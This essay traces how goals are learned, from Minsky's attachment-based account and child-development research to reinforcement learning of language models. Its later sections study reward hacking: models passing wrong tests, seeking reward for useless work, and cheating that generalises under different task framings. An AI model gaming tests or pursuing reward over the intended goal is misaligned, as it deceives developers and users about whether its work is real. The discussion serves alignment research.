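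A goal that the learner chose because it offered progress lasts only while the progress continues. Carol drops castles when U reaches 0, much as she dropped the spoon when somebody gave her a full cup. While she is building, her reward depends only on the castle, so she doesn't have to think about progress. But over a longer period, castles behave like a subgoal of getting better at things. Gershman's mixture would make her less likely to drop them, but it doesn't explain why someone would keep one particular goal for life.

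A committed vegetarian may refuse meat for fifty years, long after she has stopped getting better at it and it has stopped surprising her. No gene specifies this behavior.

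## Learning what to want from other people

Many people who refuse meat all their lives learned to do so from a parent, or from a friend or teacher they admired. Minsky thought that people get some of their highest goals this way, and the 2005 draft sketches a mechanism that could explain how.

### How praise could raise a goal

Minsky's sketch has two detectors. One responds to praise, and the other responds to the presence of an imprimer, someone to whom the child is attached. Their signals meet at an AND device, which responds only if both arrive together. Its output raises the priority of the goal the child is pursuing at the time. If an imprimer scolds the child instead, the goal's priority drops. We can write the rule as

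change in priority = k × a × m

where a is 1 for praise and −1 for blame, m is 1 if the speaker is an imprimer and 0 otherwise, and k sets the size of the change. Suppose Carol's wish to play with mud has a priority of 5 and k is 2. Praise from her mother raises it to 7 and blame lowers it to 3. A stranger leaves it at 5 either way.

Minsky's student asks why praise alone shouldn't be enough to give a child a new goal. Minsky answers that anyone could then make a child want anything, by suggesting a goal and praising her for pursuing it. Close relatives are more likely than strangers to care about her welfare, so evolution would favour children whose goals only a few people could change. Cult recruiters get round this protection by taking people away from familiar places and persuading them to break with their families, until a new leader can take the family's place. The protection can also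 fail when badly mistreated children remain attached to the person who mistreats them.

In *Attachment Simplifies*, section 17.3 of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky had given another reason for limiting the number of imprimers. He thought no child could invent a coherent system of values, so each had to copy one. A child who picked pieces from too many adults would end up with values that conflicted and partly cancelled each other out.

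At first the imprimer has to be present, but an older child can ask herself what her mother would think. To answer, she needs a mental model that predicts her mother's reactions, and Minsky suggests that this model is what we call conscience. She may not know she has it, or it may seem to her like an imaginary companion. If another part of her mind gains control of the machinery that raises and lowers goals, she can praise or scold herself, and may eventually replace the values she started with. She would still need some standard for deciding which goals deserve praise, perhaps a value she learned from her mother, such as honesty, which she could use to reject her mother's snobbery.

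Minsky knew of no brain research that had found this machinery. His student also notices that raising a goal's priority doesn't connect it with anything, so Carol's wish to play with mud could rank high among her goals and still not come to mind when she saw mud. Minsky agrees that the idea is incomplete, because it doesn't explain what should arouse the new goal or how long Carol should pursue it before giving up.

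The timing is also a problem, because by the time Carol's mother scolds her, Carol has stopped playing and run to her mother for protection. If blame lowered whatever goal was active, she would learn not to go to her mother when frightened. Her mother's words about the mess presumably direct the blame elsewhere, but Carol still has to work out which of her goals was at fault. This is the credit assignment problem again, applied to goals instead of actions. She could conclude that she shouldn't want to play with mud, get dirty, or play outdoors.

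### Attachment without feeding

Minsky took much of his evidence from the British psychiatrist John Bowlby. *Contributions of Attachment Theory and Research to Motivation Science* (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2004) traces Bowlby's interest in attachment to his work with young thieves, many of whom had lost their mothers or had disrupted childhoods. After the Second World War, he observed infants with their mothers at the Tavistock Clinic in London and helped make films about children separated from their mothers, often by a hospital stay.

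Bowlby described a typical sequence in which a separated child first protests and tries to get her mother back, then seems to despair, and later appears to lose interest in her. If the separation hasn't lasted too long, her attachment returns after they reunite, and she may insist on staying close for weeks. A child in hospital is also ill and cared for by a series of unfamiliar nurses, so these observations can't isolate the effect of separation from the mother.

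Experiments with monkeys are better controlled. Yvette Spencer-Booth and Robert Hinde separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers at about six months of age. Bowlby reports that a single six-day separation still had noticeable effects two years later, and that a thirteen-day separation had worse effects.

Psychologists had often assumed that infants become attached to whoever feeds them. Harry Harlow tested this in experiments published in 1958. He gave each of eight newborn rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four of the monkeys got their milk from the wire mother, and the other four got it from the cloth one. Both groups spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother.

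Bowlby noted that infants can become attached to other children who have done nothing to meet their physical needs. Drawing on research by Rudolph Schaffer and Peggy Emerson, he concluded that the speed and intensity of a person's responses usually mattered more for attachment than physical care. Konrad Lorenz's goslings followed the first large moving object they saw after hatching, which could be a cardboard box or Lorenz himself. Goslings can feed themselves soon after they hatch, so they don't need to learn that the object brings food.

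This is good evidence that attachment doesn't depend on feeding, but it doesn't show that attachment changes a child's other goals. Harlow's monkeys became attached to a cloth figure that could neither praise nor scold them. Bowlby thought attachment had evolved mainly as protection against predators. Minsky accepted this for animals and proposed that in people attachment also serves to teach values.

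Attachment provides an example of a goal that an animal acquires during its life. No gene specifies that a gosling should follow Lorenz, yet the gosling wants to be near him and searches for him when he is gone. One could reply that the gosling was born with the goal of following whatever it saw first, and has only learned what that is. Some researchers suspect that reward is involved. Howard Hoffman speculated that certain movements of an object trigger the release of endorphins, the brain's own opiates, and that the resulting comfort makes the object familiar.

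### Whether children adopt their parents' rules

Researchers could test Minsky's mechanism directly by having either a parent or a stranger give children the same praise for a new activity, then recording which children later pursued it when alone. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has studied the related question of why some children follow their parents' rules when nobody is watching.

*Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) describes three studies that each followed about 100 families. In one kind of test, a parent forbade a child to touch some very attractive toys, enforced the rule for a while and then left the child alone with them. In another, the child had to keep tidying up toys alone. A third offered prizes for a game that was nearly impossible to win without cheating.

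They also tested for guilt. An experimenter showed the child an object, said it was special to her, and got the child to promise to be careful with it. She had rigged the object, and it fell apart in the child's hands. Observers recorded whether the child looked away, tensed up, confessed or apologised. The experimenter soon came back with an intact copy and reassured the child.

Children who behaved well in one of these tests tended to do so in others. The differences between children were also moderately stable, with scores at different ages typically correlating in the .30s to .60s. But each test also measured much that was specific to it. The two general factors that Kochanska and Aksan identified, moral emotion and rule-following, accounted for less than half the variation in any one measure.

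In Kochanska and Aksan's *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, some toddlers eagerly adopted their mother's request as their own, which the researchers called committed compliance. Others obeyed only as long as she kept up the pressure. Committed compliance predicted how well the children had internalised rules at preschool age, but the other kind of obedience did not. In two samples, children whose mothers relied more on threats and force also followed rules less well, even after the researchers allowed for how defiant the children were.

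Kochanska, Aksan and colleagues (2004) report the result closest to Minsky's AND device in *Maternal parenting and children's conscience*. They assessed each child's security at 14 months in the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure in which the mother briefly leaves her child and then returns. They observed the mother's responsiveness and gentleness until the child was 45 months old, and measured the child's conscience at 56 months. Security did not directly predict conscience, but gentle parenting did more to promote conscience in secure children than in insecure ones.

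Minsky would also expect parenting and attachment to work together. But an insecure child is usually still attached to her mother, so her mother would count as an imprimer in both groups. The finding suggests that the quality of the attachment matters, and a device that only detects whether an imprimer is present could not register that quality.

The kind of parenting that predicted a stronger conscience also depended on the child's temperament. Kochanska followed 103 children from the age of two or three, with 99 remaining at four and 90 at five. For children who had been fearful toddlers, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at four. For fearless toddlers, a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted it at both four and five. So attachment seems to be one of several ways children learn to follow rules, and Minsky thought that attachment-based learning, if it exists,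 could be "only one part of the story".

None of this shows whether a child who leaves forbidden toys alone has a new top-level goal. She may care about the rule for its own sake, or she may want to avoid feeling guilty or to keep her mother's approval. The studies also followed existing families without assigning children to different kinds of parenting. Parents and children share genes, so an inherited trait could make a mother gentle and her child conscientious.

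### When a reward makes an activity less attractive

Some experiments suggest that ordinary rewards, which on Minsky's account teach only methods, can also change how much people want to do something. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate, with a gold seal and a ribbon, for making drawings. Others got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest got nothing.

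A week or two later, teachers put the pens out during free play. The children who had drawn for the promised certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had got nothing and 18 per cent for those who had got a surprise certificate. Lepper and colleagues called this overjustification. They proposed that a child who draws to get a certificate comes to think of drawing as something she does for certificates.

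Temporal-difference learning, at least in its simplest form, doesn't predict this. Suppose a session of drawing brings pleasure worth 1, the certificate adds 2, and the child moves her estimate of drawing's value halfway towards each result. After the session with the certificate, her estimate rises from 1 to 2. In later sessions without it, her estimate falls to 1.5, then 1.25, and approaches 1 without going below it. She should therefore draw at least as much as a child who never had a certificate.

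Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in a group differ from one another. Rewards for working on an activity reduced how much people later chose to do it by 0.40, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 puts the average rewarded person below about 66 per cent of unrewarded people. The first two kinds of reward also reduced how interesting people said the activity was, by 0.15 and 0.17.

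Cameron and Pierce had reached a very different conclusion in their 1994 analysis of about 100 experiments. They found only one negative effect, which occurred when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. The effect was small, and they considered it easy to avoid. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, argued that this analysis was flawed and that a later one by Cameron's group appeared to repeat its errors.

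The two sides agree that a reward like Lepper's certificate can make an activity less attractive, but disagree about how often this happens and why. Eisenberger and Cameron, in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, think conditioning can explain why rewards sometimes reduce interest and sometimes increase it. For example, the children who expected a certificate also made worse drawings. If they rushed to earn it and enjoyed themselves less, they could have learned that drawing was less fun, and ordinary reinforcement would explain their loss of interest.

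If Lepper and colleagues are right, though, a reward can turn an activity that a child did for its own sake into a means. Allport described the reverse in his examples of the sailor and the miser. This would blur Minsky's distinction between learning methods and learning goals. It wouldn't refute the strong reading of his claim, because the children lost interest in an old activity rather than acquiring a new top-level goal.

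Praise had the opposite effect from the certificates. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that positive feedback made people more interested in an activity and more likely to choose it later. This may not support Minsky, because the praise in such experiments usually comes from an experimenter, to whom few participants can have been attached. The effect was also weaker in children than in college students, although Minsky would expect children to be more easily influenced. Perhaps people enjoy an activity more after praise mainly because they learn that they are good at it.

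### Approval as an ordinary reward

A simpler account needs no special mechanism for changing goals. If approval is rewarding from birth, as sweetness is, a child can learn what pleases her parents the same way she learns to fill a cup. In *Social drives 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain has an innate "approval reward", which makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire seem to feel good about us, and unpleasant when they seem to feel bad about us.

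In Byrnes's model, the size of this reward depends on whether we regard the other person as a friend and on how much the encounter arouses us. He puts strangers near zero on a scale that runs from enemy to friend. For everyone on the friendly side, the model has almost the same form as Minsky's rule, but m can take any value between 0 and 1. The model therefore allows for Minsky's student, who admits that compliments from people he doesn't respect still affect him.

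Minsky holds that praise or blame acts directly on the goal. Byrnes treats it as a reward signal like any other, so on his account Carol leaves mud alone only to keep her mother's approval.

Byrnes says we can get the reward just by imagining how someone would react, which would explain why people feel ashamed of wanting something, and why they follow rules when they are alone. He guesses that most people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing. On this view, pride is imagined approval. For example, when someone important to Byrnes compliments one of his posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he thinks this is because he imagines that person reading and liking each paragraph.

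In a later post, *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes extends this to wanting itself. He argues that the desires we endorse are roughly those that would impress our friends and idols if they could read our minds. When Carol thinks of herself as a girl who wants to play with mud, she also imagines how that girl looks to her mother, and the thought becomes unpleasant. She may then wish she didn't want to play with mud. So approval could, through ordinary reinforcement, make her ashamed of the goal itself, as Minsky describes.

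Other researchers have had similar ideas. Estrada, writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, quotes the psychologist Daniel Sznycer, who calls pride "an internal reward" for acts that make others value us. Sznycer's co-author Leda Cosmides adds that people need to know what brings approval before they act, which may be why they imagine that approval in advance. But Byrnes acknowledges that his account of the brain is speculative. As far as he knows, nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that would mark someone as friend or enemy.

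People may not need approval to start wanting to follow a norm. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* considers whether people have a basic motive to follow the norms they have absorbed, as part of a set of mental mechanisms for learning norms, obeying them and punishing people who break them. If so, a child could adopt a rule because everyone around her follows it, and then want to follow it whether or not anyone approved.

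### How to tell the accounts apart

One way to test whether people want only real approval is to see whether they break rules when they are sure nobody will ever find out. Byrnes expects even a secret act to feel somewhat wrong, at least in the short term. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which may make someone anxious even if they know the spider can't get out. Minsky also expects people to behave well in private, because they carry models of their imprimers with them. A child who leaves forbidden toys alone for a few minutes would fit both accounts.

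We would learn more from what happens when someone stops caring about the person who taught her the goal. In similar experiments, psychologists made food unpleasant to rats and watched whether they kept pressing the lever. Suppose Carol learned to keep her room tidy because her mother praised her for it, and at fifteen she no longer cares what her mother thinks. In Minsky's formula, m drops to 0, so her mother can no longer change the goal, but its priority stays where it was. If tidiness was only a way to get her mother's approval, real or imagined, it no longer gets her anything she wants, and its value should fade as she learns this.

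Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore or even defy the norms of 40-year-olds, which suggests that at least some goals do fade in this way. But people sometimes keep their parents' scruples long after they have lost respect for their parents. Byrnes could reply that these people now imagine somebody else's approval. He writes that people who rebel against prevailing norms are almost certainly following norms from elsewhere, perhaps those of a film character or a historical figure. A vegetarian whose whole town mocks her could be imagining the approval of a writer she admires. But if we can always suppose that a person is imagining someone's approval, no behaviour could count against the theory. A fair test would have to establish beforehand whose opinions the person cares about.

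If Carol's tidiness outlasted every source of approval and wasn't just a habit, that would fit Minsky's mechanism. It would also fit a version of Byrnes's account in which approval trains a goal that persists after the approval ends. If that version were right, an ordinary reward would have produced a new top-level goal, and the strong reading of Minsky's claim would be false.

Kochanska and Aksan report that a secure attachment predicted conscience in fearless children, whose skin showed little electrical response to emotional stimuli, while gentle discipline predicted it in more reactive children. Byrnes's account of sociopathy might lead us to expect the reverse. Byrnes suggests that sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal, which weakens their approval reward but leaves hunger and most other drives at normal strength, so we might expect a warm relationship to have less influence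 on children who are hard to arouse. The comparison is indirect, since these were ordinary children and the stimuli were not encounters with people they loved. Still, the finding suggests that attachment may do something besides making approval more exciting.

### Where the teachers got their goals

Learning goals from other people explains how goals spread, but not how they start. If Carol dislikes mess because her mother does, and her mother dislikes it because her own mother did, somebody must have first come to dislike mess without learning it from another person.

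A reader of Byrnes's post raised a similar problem about punishment. People may punish dishonesty to show others that they value honesty, but this works only once everyone knows what such punishments mean. Byrnes replied that the pattern could begin with ordinary conflicts. Two sisters may get angry with each other if one wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Other people learn that anger tends to mean that someone dislikes what another person is doing, and they can then use anger to show their own views.

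Once people care about approval, small differences in taste can also grow into shared values. Byrnes notes that people may come to care about something partly because others do, so the shared values can be fairly arbitrary. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that people have used approval and disapproval to pass on norms by reinforcement since early in human history.

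The first person need not have held the goal for its own sake. Carol's mother may dislike muddy clothes only because she has to wash them, which would make keeping them clean a subgoal of saving herself work. Carol doesn't do the washing, but if Minsky is right about praise and blame, she could still grow up wanting to be clean for its own sake. Her mother's subgoal would then have become one of Carol's top-level goals. Similarly, a poor man who saves to survive could raise a daughter who values thrift even when she is rich. She would end up much like Allport's miser, although none of her own subgoals would have had to become independent.

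## What training on success and failure gives language models

A language model also begins by learning from people. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and picks up much of how they argue, calculate and plan. Researchers call the result a base model. Developers then train it further, partly on its own successes and failures. They know what earned reward and can test the model before and after this training, so we can see fairly directly what it adds.

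### Learning from checkable answers

Some of the training uses problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, the program runs a set of tests. Nobody has to grade the reasoning, so the model can practise on a great many problems.

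Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as before, judges each answer against the average for its group. A common version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures how spread out they are:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If one answer had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, and if seven had been right, each would have got about +0.38. This version therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

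The model still learns nothing from a problem if all eight of its answers are wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs new ways of reasoning for these problems, so Minsky's circularity objection applies here too.

Some versions do learn when every answer in the group is wrong. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of −1 for a wrong answer. If the training doesn't subtract the group's average from that reward, it can make all eight wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried.

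### Where the habit of setting subgoals comes from

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models identical training on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did badly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30 per cent.

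The researchers looked for four habits in what the models wrote: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama.

To find out whether this explained the difference, they first primed Llama by training it briefly on example solutions that displayed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the primed Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. When placeholder text replaced the reasoning in the examples, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, so simply writing more before answering didn't help. In a separate test, they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages rich in the four habits, and it again caught up with Qwen.

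Reinforcement mostly worked on habits that the models had already picked up from text. But when the researchers primed Llama with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking work and abandoning bad approaches, and weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. Subgoal setting survived when they paired it only with abandoning bad approaches. Countdown puzzles are short, so trying one combination after another may work well enough that naming subgoals adds little.

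This decline may partly reflect subgoals that the model still used but stopped writing down. The researchers counted the habits with another language model, which could detect only subgoals that appeared in the text. Later in training, Qwen did stop stating its checks in words and simply tried combinations until one worked.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed planning more closely by separating the tokens that make strategic moves in reasoning from those that carry out familiar procedures. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), models first became reliable at the procedures and then improved mainly at high-level planning. This order makes sense because a good plan earns no reward if the model keeps making mistakes in the steps. Concentrating the training on planning tokens improved performance further.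 The 2025 paper attributes the two phases partly to a hierarchy that the base models already had, which fits Gandhi and colleagues' results.

Prediction alone can also produce something like subgoals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that models trained to predict sequences learned the hidden stages of a task. Controllers acting inside these models could then combine the stages to solve harder tasks, although in one experiment the researchers supplied the true subgoals.

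### Whether the training adds abilities

Yue and colleagues asked whether training on checkable answers lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it solve the same ones more reliably. They counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in k tries. If its chance of success on each try is p, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This measure can give a very different result from a single try. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises that chance to 90 per cent on one and lowers it to 0 on the other. The model's average success rate on a single try rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 128 tries on each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

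Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, coding and questions about images, the trained models did better than the base models with one try or a few, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries at each problem.

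A model with 128 tries might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. They concluded that the base models could already produce the kind of reasoning the trained models used. Learning from a stronger model's output, by contrast, added new kinds of reasoning.

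One response was to train for much longer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the ProRL project found lasting gains in a model's ability to solve some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but no further progress on others.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* how more reliable steps could produce a new ability. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time solves a five-step problem with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises its success on each step to 70 per cent, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. The model is then about 69 times as likely to solve the problem, although none of the steps is new to it.

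They tested this with invented systems of algebra, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. The models practised only single operations and then had to solve problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 tries, trained models solved 22.6 per cent at least one time in eight. This illustrates Newell's argument for rewarding parts of a problem, because rewarding only complete five-step solutions would have given the base model almost nothing to learn from.

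But a model with a success rate of 0.0024 would succeed about once in 410 tries, so failing 128 times doesn't prove that it can't solve the problem. Yue and colleagues might therefore count the improvement as greater reliability, while Wang and colleagues call it a new ability. Either way, the difference between one success in 410 tries and one in six is very large for a user.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that could search a collection of documents. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding the director of a film and then looking up the director's nationality. Given 64 tries at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, having gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen more than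 a fifth of the time, so this is weak evidence of a new ability. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the model gained three and lost three.

The comparison with imitation is stronger. Another copy of the model learned to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems, and it solved only 73 of the questions. The model trained by reinforcement solved nine questions that this copy couldn't and missed one that the copy solved. Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement mainly improved the model's use of the information it retrieved, by favouring strategies the model already had.

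The newest studies suggest that training can add and remove abilities at the same time. Chen and colleagues found that some problems a base model had failed in 256 tries became solvable during training, but the model stopped being able to solve a larger number that it could solve before. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average success on one try rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while success within 256 tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

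They explain this by which problems produce most of the training updates. If a model solves a problem on one try in eight, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion, so more practice on that problem can't noticeably improve its score with 256 tries. Yet most updates come from problems like this. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model had failed all eight tries, the score rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

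*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) found much the same. With 128 tries per problem, training on easy problems lowered a small model's score on all three tests, by between 1.8 and 4.7 points. Training on hard problems raised it by 1.1 points on one test and left it within a point of the base model's on the other two. With longer training on hard problems, the model solved more and more of the problems the base model had never solved, but it stopped solving easier ones, and its overall score fell.

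This may explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions. In ordinary mathematics, a base model can already solve many problems, so forgetting some of them hides the gains from training. On unfamiliar tasks, like some of ProRL's, it has little to forget. The hard problems in this experiment had been solved during an earlier round of training, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to solve anything with enough practice.

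*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked inside the network for new abilities. It identified 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and it interprets these as behaviours that training built from scratch. The model could also have been using these features for something else before.

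The evidence now suggests that training on checkable answers mostly makes a model's existing methods more reliable, which can let it solve longer problems, though training on the hardest problems can add more. These experiments used fairly small models, so the balance between these effects may differ in larger ones. In every experiment, the checking program applied the same test of success throughout, so the results concern a model's methods and leave open what the trained model aims at.

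### Why a rewarded model need not aim at reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that even a very capable learner need not come to aim at reward itself. Many researchers had assumed it would. In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, nothing has trained it to want the button pressed.

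Turner also considered the objection that training selects whatever earns the most reward, so it must select learners that aim at reward. He answered that training selects just as strongly for learners that aim at anything that always accompanies reward, as reaching the end wall did in CoinRun. Evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. Some, for example, keep updating the value of every situation until they find the policy that earns the most. Turner thinks that a learner in the real world could never explore enough for this guarantee to apply. A later note limits his argument to policy gradient methods and similar methods.

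Turner's argument is less secure for language models, which he admitted he hadn't yet analysed. His robot starts with no idea of reward, but a language model has read about reward, tests and grades before its reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already consider how an answer will score, and if such thoughts lead to good answers, training will strengthen them too.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a measure of success, which guides learning, from a target state, which the learner tries to bring about. It also claims that people are born with very few target states and learn the rest from feedback. If that is right, feedback can give people new target states during their lives, which the strong reading of Minsky's claim denies. But these target states might still be subgoals, and the measure of success has to come from somewhere other than feedback, as the weak reading says.

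### Several motives for the same behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) develops the idea that many motives can fit the same reward. It treats a motive as a pattern in the network that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. Training strengthens a motive if the actions it favours earn reward. The table shows how three possible motives would affect what a coding model does when it earns reward for each test its code passes.

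| What the model aims at | All the tests are correct | One of the tests is wrong | It can earn a high reward for useless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | Passes them all | Fails the wrong test | Has no reason to do it |
| Passing tests | Passes them all | Passes them all | Has no reason to do it |
| Reward | Passes them all | Passes them all | Does it |

If every test in training is correct, all three motives earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the model ends up with. If some of the tests are wrong, training works against the motive the developers wanted. The last column describes an experiment developers could run to find out whether a model seeks reward.

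Two other possibilities fit the first column. A model could have several motives, each of which matters only in certain kinds of task. Or it could have some distant goal and pursue reward in training only as a subgoal.

The essay adds an argument similar to Allport's. If a model pursues reward only as a means to a distant goal, but training never gives it an occasion to do anything except earn reward, the rest of its motivation may fade, leaving it to pursue reward for its own sake. The essay presents this as a possibility and doesn't cite a case where it has happened.

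According to the essay, when several motives earn equal reward, a network may favour those that are simple to represent, quick to act on, or already familiar from pretraining. One reader objected to the essay's separate argument that some kinds of motive are more likely because there are more of them, saying that this proves little without knowing which motives a network learns easily. Another doubted that the essay's model would still apply to a system that kept learning while people used it.

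The essay's definition of a motive is also very broad. According to a footnote, it can describe any behaviour if we assign the model a separate motive for each thing it does. The same was true of the fixed reward function that switched from full cups to clean clothes when Carol's mother scolded her. The approach is useful only if researchers name the possible motives in advance and then test situations in which those motives lead to different actions, as in the table.

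In May 2026, a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledged a more serious gap. The model leaves out AI systems' reflection on their own motives, which the paper describes as possibly the main influence on those motives. The paper also predicts that AI systems will pick up motives from one another through something like human culture, once they can stay coherent for long enough.

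### How instructions change what a reward teaches

Sometimes a model earns reward by cheating on a task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, the way researchers framed a task during training changed how rewarded cheating carried over to other situations.

Suppose Carol's mother promises her a sweet for filling a cup, and Carol puts a big stone in it so that she needs less mud. If her mother had told her to use only mud, the sweet rewards her for breaking a rule. If her mother had said that any trick was allowed, the sweet rewards her for following instructions. Carol might become more willing to break other rules in the first case but not in the second.

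The policy gradient allows this effect because it reinforces an action in a particular situation, and a language model's situation includes its instructions. The same cheating can therefore change the network differently under different instructions, even if it earns the same reward.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how developers might use this. If a reward function favours something that the instructions forbid, training discourages the model from following instructions. Developers can try to correct the reward, or they can change the training instructions to match what it favours. A model inclined to follow instructions can then earn full reward without losing that inclination. The essay also mentions a model at Anthropic that seemed to care about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation, so a motive that training strengthens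 for one kind of task need not drive the model's behaviour in others.

The framing study is good evidence that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. It is weaker evidence about top-level goals, because a model that cheats in new situations may have cheating as a goal in itself, or it may have learned that people who set such tasks don't mind.

### What the rest of the training contributes

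Pretraining shapes far more than a model's first attempts at an answer. The behavioural selection essay argues that it strongly influences current models' behaviour even after reinforcement learning. For example, many models finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward, so those cheats are never reinforced.

Nguyen and colleagues have more direct evidence that reinforcement learning changes models relatively little. They made a linear approximation of each trained model, based on the model it started as, and measured how much the approximation's predictions differed from the trained model's. On their scale, where 0 means identical predictions, the difference was between 0.04 and 0.13 for models trained by reinforcement, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained to imitate written answers. This doesn't show that a model's motives stay the same, because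 a small change in a network can still alter which of its existing habits takes over.

Developers also give models written principles. A reader of the behavioural selection essay notes that OpenAI teaches its models a specification of how they should behave, and that Anthropic trains its models on documents about themselves and on text they generate. The reader considers this kind of training the most promising way to shape a model's motives and doubts that the essay's framework can explain it. The essay's author replied that much of this training also uses reinforcement, and that the framework can cover other ways of selecting behaviour.

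Principles can state the intended goal, which a reward of 1 or 0 can't. Even if working code and passed tests earn the same reward, a document can explain that the tests matter only because people want code that works. The essay suggests that this could give the intended motive a head start. The motive still might not last, especially if ignoring the principle earned more reward.

For many tasks, such as giving advice, no program can check the answer. Developers then often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. A common formula is

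chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people choose answer A over answer B 73 per cent of the time, A's score should be about 1 higher than B's. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores.

These choices reflect both what people want and what they believe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's top-level goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Suppose people want correct advice and prefer longer answers because they think length is a sign of care. The reward model may then give long answers higher scores even when the extra length adds nothing. People valued length only as a means to correct advice, but the language model could come to pursue it for its own sake, much as Carol could grow up wanting clean clothes because her mother disliked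 washing them.
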